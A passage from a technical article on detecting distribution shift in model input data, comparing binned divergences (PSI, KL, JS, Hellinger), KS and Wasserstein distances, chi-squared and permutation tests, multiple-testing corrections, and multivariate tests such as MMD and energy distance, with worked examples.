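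The usual remedy is to replace zero with a small number, which then largely determines the result. *Harbormaster* uses a floor of 0.000001. If one of ten equal reference bins is empty in the current sample, that bin alone adds about 1.15 to PSI. With a floor of 0.0001, it would add 0.69. The unstable population indicator adds 1/n to both shares inside the logarithm, where n is the combined size of the two samples. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the same bin would add 0.53. None of these figures is much evidence about the customers. In a current sample of 20, an average of 1.2 of the ten bins will be empty by chance even if nothing has changed.

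The JS divergence avoids this problem because the mixture M has a share above zero in every bin where either sample does. The empty bin adds 0.035 to the divergence and needs no floor. Ba recommends JS as the default when some categories are small, which seems right, although total variation and the Hellinger distance also stay finite.

Bins that are thin but not empty affect the PSI less than some warnings suggest. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an income bracket grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of bad borrowers. They expect this bin to dominate the PSI, but it contributes only (0.005 − 0.001) × ln 5, or about 0.006.

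### Units and outliers

The KS distance does not change if the analyst replaces income with its logarithm, or applies any other transformation that keeps the values in order. Wasserstein-1 has the unit of the feature, which makes it easier to interpret ("customers are 1.5 years older") but harder to compare across features. Shift A is 1.5 in years and 18 in months, and dividing by the reference standard deviation gives about 0.13 in both units. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* standardises its features and then averages the Wasserstein-1 distances over all of them. That average would barely change if one feature shifted badly while a hundred others stayed stable.

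The distance is also sensitive to outliers. If two samples of 1,000 customers are identical except that one customer's age is 999 instead of 39, W₁ is 960/1,000, or 0.96 years. That is nearly twice the distance for shift B, which involved 5% of the customers. The KS distance is at most 0.001. Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2020) note in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* that a single outlier can raise Wasserstein-2, a version based on squared distances, without limit. They propose capping how much moving any one case can add to the total. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) also uses a cap, which limits the influence of outliers.

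Capping extreme values makes sense when they are typing errors, but it is harder to justify when they are real, because they may be the shift the analyst is looking for. Wasserstein-1 is useful for detecting changes in the tails because it is sensitive to these values. If the top 1% of incomes average 500,000 and then double, W₁ is 5,000, while the KS distance is at most 0.01.

### The distance between samples and the distance between distributions

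The shares so far have been exact, but in practice the analyst has only samples from P and Q, and uses the distance between the samples to estimate the distance between the distributions. Because a distance can't be negative, chance differences between samples don't cancel out over many comparisons, so the estimate is above zero on average even when P equals Q.

When nothing has changed, the PSI between samples of n and m cases averages roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins. With four bins and 300 customers in each sample, that is 0.02, as large as the PSI for shift A. With 100 in each it is 0.06, and with 10,000 in each it is 0.0006. Total variation is also above zero when nothing has changed, averaging about 0.10 with four equal bins and 100 customers in each sample, which is twice its true value for shift A or B.

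Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, checked such averages by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples with no shift and sorting the values into ten bins. The mean PSI was 0.0183, the mean KL divergence 0.0091 and the mean JS divergence 0.0023. They give the size of each sample as 500, but their formula predicts a mean PSI of 0.036 for that size, and the published figures fit samples of 1,000.

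More bins increase this excess. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) proves a lower bound on the error in estimating the L₁ distance, which is twice the total variation. Even when one distribution is known exactly, plugging in estimated shares for the other gives a worst-case squared error at least proportional to the number of bins divided by the sample size. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about twice as much data to keep this bound the same.

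If a feature is measured so finely that no value occurs twice, then without bins, the set of values in the reference sample has a share of 1 in that sample and 0 in the current one. The total variation between the samples is then always 1, even when P equals Q, as *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) points out. The KS distance doesn't have this problem. Its estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, whatever the distributions are, as *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) notes.

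### Why values of different distances can't be compared

Shift A has a total variation of 0.05, a Hellinger distance of 0.071, a PSI of 0.020, a JS divergence of 0.0025 and a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1.5 years. These values describe the same shift on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half of PSI and JS is about an eighth of PSI, so an alarm threshold of 0.1 chosen for PSI would be about eight times too high for JS. These ratios don't hold for large shifts, because JS cannot exceed 0.693 and PSI has no upper limit.

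The same measure can also give different values in different software. KL, JS and PSI are about 44% larger with base-2 logarithms than with natural logarithms. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the JS divergence. For shift A this is 0.050, about twenty times the JS value above.

No table could convert one distance into another, because two distances can rank the same shifts in different orders. Gibbs and Su measure how far two distributions are from a uniform distribution over ten values. The first has 60% of its cases on one value and 10% on each of four others, and the second has 20% on each of five values. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences are 1.075 and 0.693. *EMD-L1* compares three histograms that describe shapes. By the L₁ distance, the second histogram is closer to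 the third (0.875) than to the first (1.0), but by the earth mover's distance it is much closer to the first (0.5 against 1.56).

Values of one distance don't necessarily add up over time either. A *metric* is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only when the distributions are equal, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Total variation, Hellinger, KS, Wasserstein-1 and the square root of JS are metrics, but KL and PSI are not. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* claims the triangle inequality for its smoothed PSI, but its formula for two normal distributions contradicts this. With a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by d, the symmetrised KL divergence is d². If a feature rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the PSI between neighbouring months is about 0.01, but after ten months the PSI compared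 with the start is about 1. A lender who compared only neighbouring months would miss this large shift.

*Understanding Concept Drift* prefers total variation and Hellinger because they are metrics. A survey summarised in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) recommends Hellinger for one feature or a few. However, only Wasserstein-1 gives different values for A and B, so neither recommendation helps to distinguish them. For an ordered feature, computing Wasserstein-1 alongside one of the others is sensible.

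| Distance | A | B | Range | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | Bins | No use of order; little weight on rare bins |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 to infinity | Bins; current cases in every bin that has reference cases | Infinite if such a bin is empty; depends on direction; no use of order |
| JS | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 to 0.693 | Bins | No use of order |
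| Hellinger | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 to 1.414 | Bins | No use of order |
| PSI | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 to infinity | Bins; cases from both samples in each | Infinite, or set by the floor, if a bin is empty on one side; no use of order |
| KS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | Ordered values | No measure of how far cases move; little weight on tails |
| Wasserstein-1 | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 0 to the width of the feature's range | Ordered values and a meaningful unit | Changes with the unit; a single outlier can dominate |

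## When is the difference in one feature larger than chance?

Lenders often compare PSI with two fixed cut-offs. A value below 0.1 calls for no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a value of 0.25 or more may mean the lender has to rebuild the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also coined the name PSI. Lewis did not tie the cut-offs to a significance level, a sample size or a shift that would harm a model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that analysts use such cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real shifts.

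### PSI when nothing has changed

Suppose the analyst sorts n current cases and m reference cases into B bins. If P equals Q and every bin holds enough cases, PSI roughly follows a known distribution:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

χ²(B − 1) is the chi-squared distribution with B − 1 *degrees of freedom*, which is the distribution of a sum of B − 1 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. It appears because ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is close to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/pᵢ when the two shares are nearly equal, so PSI is close to Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ, a sum of squared chance differences. Only B − 1 of the differences can vary freely, because the shares add up to 1.

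The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom. With ten bins and a reference sample so large that 1/m hardly matters, PSI therefore averages 9/50 = 0.18 for 50 current cases and 9/200 = 0.045 for 200. A lender with 50 new customers should expect a PSI in Lewis's "closer look" range even if nothing has changed.

To turn PSI into a test at the 0.05 level, replace the average of 9 with 16.9, which this distribution exceeds 5% of the time. The threshold is then 0.34 for 50 cases, 0.085 for 200 and 0.0017 for 10,000. It falls because, with a fixed set of bins and no shift, PSI tends to fall as the sample grows. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* suggests instead that larger samples may need higher thresholds because PSI tends to rise with sample size.

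The formula understates how often small samples give a high PSI. Potgieter and colleagues drew a million samples from ten equally common categories and compared each with the true shares. PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 cases, compared with about 19% under the formula. For samples of 100, the figures were 0.86% and about 0.3%. With five categories and 50 cases, PSI reached 0.25 in 2.3% of samples.

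Potgieter and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a real shift, whose true PSI was 0.1. With ten categories, PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. The true PSI is well below 0.25, so a precise estimate should be too, and the low rate at 500 is not the failure of the cut-off that they take it to be. A better objection is that nobody has shown that a shift starts to matter at 0.25.

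Simulation avoids the approximation. Du Pisanie and colleagues treat the reference shares as exact, draw many samples from them, each as large as the current sample, and compute the PSI of each. They set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated PSIs exceed. The same method works for any other binned distance.

Potgieter and colleagues propose instead testing the hypothesis that no category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ. This is closer to what a bank wants to know than whether anything has changed. However, they recommend setting δ in proportion to the chance variation of a share, so it shrinks as the sample grows, and the test can flag shifts that few banks would want to rebuild a model over. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, the status turns from green to amber at a shift of about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percentage points,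 and to red at about 31.

### False alarms in a monitoring experiment

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. It used Adult Income, a standard set of census records with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference distribution and compared it with the reference sample, so every alarm was false. Singh calculated PSI with ten equal-frequency bins and set the alarm threshold at 0.2.

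The table compares the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs, to the number the chi-squared formula predicts. The prediction assumes a large reference sample, independent features and an alarm whenever any feature exceeds 0.2.

| Batch size | Average PSI, by formula | Chance that one stable feature exceeds 0.2 | Alarm days predicted | Alarm days observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
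| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.0008% | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

The prediction is accurate at 50 cases but far off at 100. Dependence between the features can't explain the gap, because 14 features with a 1.8% chance of an alarm each would cause at most 7.5 alarm days, however they were related. The formula's known error in small samples is also too small to explain it.

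Sparse bins are a more likely cause. Several Adult Income features are categories with many rare values. For example, about nine in ten people in the data were born in the United States, and the rest were born in dozens of other countries. Suppose one category holds 90% of the reference sample and ten others hold 1% each. In a batch of 100, an average of 3.7 of the rare categories will be empty. If the software replaces each empty share with 0.0001, the default in the Python library rapidstats, every empty category adds about 0.046 to PSI. The average PSI is then about 0.20, twice the formula's value for 11 bins. One such feature would raise a false alarm on roughly half of days. In a batch of 200, the average PSI falls to about 0.09 and alarms become rare, which resembles the pattern in the table.

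This remains a guess, because Singh's listed settings don't include how the categorical features were binned. Equal-frequency bins would merge most of the rare countries. Still, the chi-squared formula is unreliable for PSI when some bins are nearly empty.

Singh also added a gradual increase in age to test the detectors. With batches of 200 and a final increase of 20 years, PSI raised an alarm on 84% of the shifted days and a KS test on 90%. With a final increase of five years, the figures were 40% and 30%. PSI's higher alarm rate on the smaller shift is hard to interpret because PSI also raised eight times as many false alarms (1.6 days against 0.2).

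Evidently AI's monitoring library uses tests at the 0.05 level when the reference sample has at most 1,000 rows, and distances with a threshold of 0.1 when it has more. This rule ignores the size of the current sample. Suppose an analyst chooses the JS distance (the square root of the JS divergence) for a feature with ten equally common categories, and compares 50 new cases with a large reference sample. Even if the distribution hasn't changed, the distance averages about 0.15, which is above the threshold.

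### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test compares counts. The analyst works out how many cases each sample would have in each bin if the two samples had the same shares, and adds up the squared deviations:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected

The sum runs over every bin in both samples. A bin's expected count in one sample is the bin's total across both samples multiplied by that sample's share of all cases. If P equals Q, the statistic roughly follows the chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

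In the earlier example of shift A, 5% of the customers move from their 20s to their 50s. With 300 customers in each sample, the counts are 75, 75, 75 and 75 in the reference sample and 60, 75, 75 and 90 in the current one. The chi-squared statistic is 3.03, far below the threshold of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom. Dividing the PSI of 0.0203 by (1/300 + 1/300) gives 3.04. So for a modest shift and well-filled bins, the chi-squared test and a PSI test with the right threshold are practically the same.

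The test assumes that the cases are independent and that the expected counts aren't too small. A common rule requires an expected count of at least five in every bin, because smaller counts make the statistic change in large steps, which the chi-squared distribution approximates poorly. An analyst with rare categories can merge them, though this may hide a shift between them, or find the threshold by permutation. Unlike PSI, the statistic stays finite when a bin is empty in one sample, because the expected count is calculated from both samples combined.

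*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports results from eBay in which PSI seems to do much better than chi-squared. The company randomly assigns visitors to 100 equal buckets and checks whether the buckets fill evenly. In 306 experiments with no known fault, the chi-squared test raised 31 false alarms, Anderson–Darling four, KS one and PSI none.

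The difference comes from the threshold. Nie and colleagues compared the observed shares with exactly 1/100, so chance alone gives a PSI of about χ²(99)/n. But they set the threshold as if the reference shares came from a second sample of the same size, which doubled the threshold and made a false alarm almost impossible. Their samples, which ranged from half a million to several billion visitors, were still large enough for PSI to detect 32 of 33 imbalances they had planted. The chi-squared test rejected in 10.6% of their simulated cases without a fault, which suggests they ran it at a significance level of around 0.10. A chi-squared test with an equally strict threshold should have performed about as well as PSI.

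### Tests that use the order of the values

The KS test rejects when the KS distance D is too large for the sample sizes. In the large-sample formula that Wong gives, the test rejects if

D > c(α) × √((n + m)/(nm)), where c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2))

and α is the significance level. At 0.05, c is 1.358, which gives the thresholds mentioned earlier, 0.192 for 100 cases per sample and 0.019 for 10,000.

The same threshold works for income, age or any other continuous feature because D depends only on the order of the pooled values. Viehmann (2021) notes that computers can now find exact p-values for much larger samples than before, and corrects a rounding problem in the calculation. With 100 cases in each sample, D can only be a multiple of 0.01, so the exact test rejects when D is at least 0.20 and has a false positive rate of about 3.6%.

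The Cramér–von Mises (CvM) test uses all the gaps between the cumulative curves instead of only the largest. It adds up the squared gaps at all the pooled values z:

CvM = nm/(n + m)² × Σ (F(z) − G(z))²

The Anderson–Darling (AD) test does the same but first divides each squared gap by H(z)(1 − H(z)), where H(z) is the share of the pooled cases at or below z. The largest value is left out because this product is zero there. Gaps due to chance are smaller near the ends of the range, and the division compensates for that. A gap at the 1st percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median.

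The table shows the results of all four tests on shift A and on shift B, in which the same 5% of customers move only from their 20s to their 30s. Each sample has 1,000 customers, the shares match the earlier example exactly, and ages are spread evenly within each decade.

| Test | A | B | Threshold at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 10.1 | 10.1 | 7.81 |
| KS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| CvM | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
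| AD | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.49 |

The chi-squared test rejects the null hypothesis of no shift for both A and B. The Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests reject it only for A, where the gap persists over several decades. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't reject it for either shift.

Two simulation studies from medical statistics show where each of the ordered tests is strongest. Both use the tests to check whether treated and untreated patients have similar covariates, with some patients weighted more heavily than others. In *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026), when the weights were unrelated to the data, KS found a difference in the centre of the distribution in 27.7% of samples, AD in 15.5% and CvM in 14.8%. AD found a difference in the tails in 66.7% of samples, CvM in 42.0% and KS in 39.2%. AD and CvM also did better than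 KS when the difference was spread over the whole range.

Linden (2026) extended the three tests to more than two groups and found the same pattern with three groups. With 4,000 patients, AD detected the tail difference 61.8% of the time, while the other two tests rejected hardly more often than they would by chance. KS is less dependable in the centre, where AD also overtook it when researchers estimated the weights from the data. AD looks like the better default for an analyst who doesn't know where a shift will appear.

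### What ties do

The standard thresholds for KS, CvM and AD assume a continuous feature, in which no two cases have the same value. Ties usually make the KS test reject too rarely. A yes/no feature, such as car ownership, is an extreme case. If half of the population owns a car and each sample has 100 people, the KS test rejects only when the samples' ownership rates differ by at least 20 percentage points. Chance produces such a gap only about 0.6% of the time, compared with the nominal false positive rate of 5%, so the test loses considerable power. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) reports the same effect in radiation data, where the detector rounds energies into bins and the KS test's p-values come out too large.

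For features without a natural order, the chi-squared test is a better choice than the KS test. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention one such feature, whether a customer applies for credit at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The KS test needs a cumulative curve, so the analyst has to put these four options in some order, and another order can give another result. Singh converted the categories in the Adult Income data to numbers before running the KS test, so the order of those numbers affected the results.

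### Finding the threshold by shuffling

A permutation test needs no formula for the distribution of the statistic, and ties do not invalidate it. To compare n current cases with m reference cases, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Compute the statistic T for the real samples.
2. Pool all n + m cases and shuffle the sample labels, keeping n current labels and m reference labels.
3. Recompute the statistic, repeating every step that used the labels. If the bins came from the reference sample, for example, each shuffle needs new bins.
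4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, and compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T)/(R + 1).

The test is valid because of *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the pooled cases between the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is true if P equals Q and the cases are independent. The statistic from the real labelling is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all R + 1 statistics. With R = 999, the chance that it ranks among the top 50 of 1,000 is 5%, or less if there are ties. This holds for any number of cases, any distribution and any choice of statistic. The KS formula, by contrast, can be poor for finite samples, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) points out.

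Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that a test with a limited number of random shuffles is exact. Statisticians used to regard it as an approximation to a test that uses every possible shuffle. Exactness requires the two 1s in the formula, which count the real labelling. Without them, the p-value can be zero, and the false positive rate can exceed the significance level. Additional shuffles mainly make the result more stable and slightly increase power. Choi and Kim (2026) report in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* that with enough shuffles, power is almost the same as with all possible shuffles.

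Very small samples limit how low the p-value can go. Suppose three reference customers are aged 25, 31 and 40, and three current ones are aged 47, 52 and 60. The samples don't overlap, so the KS distance is 1. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two labelled groups of three. Swapping the two groups leaves a symmetric statistic like the KS distance unchanged, so at least two of the 20 divisions give the largest value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, and the test can't reject at the 0.05 level, whatever the data. With four customers in each group there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

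*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a general lower limit of 1/n! for the p-value, where n is the total number of cases, or 1/720 for the six cases here. A two-sample test can't reach this limit because reordering cases within a group doesn't change the test statistic. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) compares the KS test with other statistics and shows that its p-values are especially coarse. With four cases in each group, the smallest possible KS p-value is 0.029, which occurs when the samples don't overlap, and the next smallest is 0.23.

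A permutation test is a test of exchangeability, so it can reject for reasons other than a difference between P and Q. In the gamma-ray study, it had a higher false positive rate than the ordinary KS test, and the problem was worse for larger map squares. A larger square probably combines places with different background radiation, which would make readings from different visits non-exchangeable even if nothing has changed. Ties made the ordinary test less likely to reject, which hid part of the problem.

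### Testing many features

An analyst who tests 14 independent features at the 0.05 level has a 51% chance of at least one false positive when nothing has changed. With 100 features, the chance is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 features, each test uses a level of 0.0005, and the chance of any false positive stays at or below 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 whether or not the features are related. The correction also lowers power. With 100 cases in each sample, c(α) rises from 1.358 to 2.036, which raises the KS threshold from 0.192 to 0.288. Lowering the threshold back to 0.192 would require about 225 cases in each sample.

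For permutation tests, the correction also requires more shuffles, since a p-value of 0.0005 is possible only with at least 1,999. Very small samples can also make a p-value that low impossible. With seven cases in each sample, the KS test can't give a p-value below about 0.0006, even with every possible shuffle. Holm's method, one of the corrections that Linden offers, gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

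The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among all rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/100. It then rejects the null hypothesis for that feature and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.0013 and 0.0019, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first feature, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four because each p-value is below its limit (0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020). The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

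Bonferroni is the better choice when investigating each flagged feature takes a lot of time or money. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an analyst who wants a list of features that may have shifted and can accept that about one in twenty may be false positives. For a single alarm about the whole dataset, Benjamini–Hochberg is at least as sensitive as Bonferroni. If nothing has changed, every rejection is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% also limits the chance of any alarm to 5%.

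The published counts do not support Singh's conclusion that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms. The standard and corrected counts are identical at all ten batch sizes for KS and for two methods that test all features together, MMD and least-squares density difference (LSDD). Singh also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, but it should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. There is no reason to divide by the number of features for MMD or LSDD, because each produces a single p-value.

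Even the standard KS counts seem to include a correction already. Fourteen uncorrected tests should raise a false alarm on about 15 days out of 30, yet Singh reports no more than 0.4. One likely explanation is alibi-detect, a Python library from the company Seldon that Singh lists among the tools for the experiment. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the manual page for the library's KS detector, explains that the detector tests each feature separately and then applies either a Bonferroni or a false discovery correction. Bonferroni is the default in Seldon's source code. It would reduce the expected number of false-alarm days to at most 1.5, and the many ties in the Adult Income data would lower it further.

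Singh's MMD and LSDD tests used 100 shuffles, so a p-value that counts the real labelling can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Neither test could then have raised an alarm at the corrected level of 0.007, but both did at several batch sizes. Either the software left the real labelling out of the count or the corrected level was never applied. The experiment is useful evidence about PSI in small batches, but not about the effect of a Bonferroni correction.

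### Changes that these tests can't detect

All of these tests examine one feature at a time, so they can detect only changes in marginal distributions. If the correlation between two standard normal features changes from +0.8 to −0.8, as in the earlier example, the null hypothesis is still true for each feature. KS tests with a Bonferroni correction will reject it for either feature at most 5% of the time, whether the samples contain 100 cases or 10 million.

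An analyst who suspected this change could also test the sum of the two features. The standard deviation of the sum falls from 1.90 to 0.63, and the KS distance between its two distributions is about 0.24, above the threshold of 0.192 for samples of 100. But the analyst would need to know which pair to add. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all their sums raises the threshold to about 0.35, so the test would usually miss the shift.

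## How can all features be tested together?

A test that compares whole cases can detect changes in how features relate without checking every pair. A case with 100 features is a point in a space with 100 dimensions. If P equals Q, the points from the two samples should be well mixed. If P and Q differ, points are on average closer to others from their own sample than to those from the other sample. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the energy distance and graph-based tests all measure this mixing, and each gives a single p-value for all the features.

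### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two cases are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the cases across all features. The score is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the *bandwidth* σ. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the standard account of MMD, show that its square is

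MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E stands for the average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within P and within Q, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. When P equals Q, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

With m reference cases and n current cases, the analyst replaces each average with an average over pairs:

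MMD²ᵤ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(mn)

The within-sample sums leave out each case's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would make the samples look more different than they are. This makes the estimate *unbiased*. Unlike PSI, it averages zero when nothing has changed, so it is sometimes negative.

A tiny example shows the whole test. The reference sample is {0, 1}, the current sample is {2, 3}, and σ is 1. Two points have a similarity of 0.607 if they are one unit apart, 0.135 if they are two apart and 0.011 if they are three apart. Apart from swapping the samples, there are three ways to split the four points into pairs:

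| Reference | Current | Similarity within reference | Similarity within current | Average similarity between | MMD²ᵤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.769 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.645 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.124 |

The real split has the highest MMD², 0.769. Swapping the two samples' labels leaves MMD² unchanged, so two of the six possible labellings reach this value, and the permutation p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. With only two cases in each sample, this test can't give a lower p-value, whatever the data.

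A more realistic example is the pair of standard normal features whose correlation changes from +0.8 to −0.8. With a bandwidth of 1, the average similarity is 0.394 within each distribution and 0.333 between them, so MMD² is 0.121. If nothing had changed, the estimate from 100 cases per sample would have a standard deviation of about 0.007. A permutation test will therefore detect this shift almost every time, unlike the KS tests on separate features.

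The analyst has to shuffle because the distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis depends on the unknown P. Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that is valid for every distribution, but it is very strict. With 100 cases per sample, it is an MMD² of about 0.24, compared with roughly 0.013 for the permutation threshold, so a test that used it would usually miss the change in correlation.

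The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among all functions that are smooth in a sense set by the kernel. The function with the largest difference is called the *witness function*. Its value at any point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to the reference cases minus the average similarity of t to the current cases. It is strongly positive where reference cases are relatively common and strongly negative where current cases are. After a rejection, an analyst can therefore use it to find the cases that contribute most to the shift.

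### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when P equals Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance itself instead of its square. Gretton and colleagues give the polynomial kernel of degree two as an example of one that isn't. With this kernel, MMD depends only on averages, variances and correlations, so it is zero for two distributions that match in these respects, even if one has much heavier tails.

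An analyst can also accidentally lose this property by computing a separate similarity score for each feature and adding the scores. The resulting MMD² is the sum of the features' separate MMD² values, so it is exactly zero for the change in correlation. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem. The Gaussian kernel does this automatically because the exponential of a sum is a product.

With a characteristic kernel, the test will detect any fixed difference if the samples are large enough, but they may have to be very large. The three yes/no features from the earlier example behave like fair coin tosses until the third starts to depend on the other two. If the features are coded as 0 and 1 and the bandwidth is 1, this shift gives an MMD² of only 0.0076. With 100 cases in each sample, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.0064, so the test will usually miss the shift. With 1,000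 cases in each, the standard deviation is about 0.0006 and the test will almost always detect it.

No two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the shift. Gretton and colleagues prove this by construction. Suppose Q is the distribution that picks one case at random from 10,000 cases drawn from a continuous distribution P. P and Q are very different, since Q can produce only 10,000 distinct values. But a sample of 100 from Q has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats (slightly less than the 63% they give), in which case it looks exactly like a sample from P.

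### Choosing the bandwidth

The table shows how the bandwidth affects the test for the change in correlation, with 100 cases in each sample. The last column is MMD² divided by the standard deviation that chance alone produces.

| Bandwidth | MMD² | Standard deviation by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.00016 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.007 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |

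With a bandwidth of 0.01, almost every pair of cases has a similarity near zero, so the result depends on the few pairs that lie very close together. With a bandwidth of 10, every similarity is close to 1, and MMD² is roughly the squared distance between the two samples' averages, divided by σ². Both features still average zero after the shift, so this distance barely reflects it. At either extreme the test still has the correct false positive rate but loses nearly all its power.

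The usual choice is the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of cases in the pooled data. Here that is about 1.6, which works well. The calculation ignores the sample labels, so the analyst can keep the same bandwidth for every shuffle. On recordings of brain activity, Gretton and colleagues found that the test missed shifts about as often when they set the bandwidth on the same data they tested as when they set it on separate data.

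The median heuristic has little theory behind it. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) notes that it can do badly when the distributions differ on a scale far from the median distance. This is probably true of the restaurant tips described earlier, which differ from one another by about a dollar. A bandwidth of that size would smooth over most of a change in rounding, much as one-dollar bins do.

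One remedy is to combine several bandwidths in a single test. Chatterjee and Ramdas used one, two and four times the median on ten correlated features whose variances had all risen by 30%, and power improved. Combining a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel, both at the median bandwidth, did not help in the same way. An analyst can try several bandwidths and report the lowest p-value only if they repeat the search after every shuffle. Other methods learn the kernel from part of the data, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

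### Energy distance

Gábor Székely introduced the energy distance in the 1980s and later developed it with Maria Rizzo. It uses distances instead of similarities:

Energy distance = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Some writers call the square root of this quantity the energy distance. The quantity is zero only when P equals Q, provided both distributions have finite averages. In the example with four points, the average distance is 2 between the samples and 1 within each of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The other two splits both give −1, so the p-value is again 1/3.

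The energy distance is a form of MMD. As Chatterjee and Ramdas set out, the kernel that connects them is

k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from zero. When this kernel goes into the formula for MMD², the terms in ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel, and what remains is exactly half the energy distance. A permutation test therefore gives the same p-value with either. Any method for speeding up MMD that works with this kernel also works for the energy distance.

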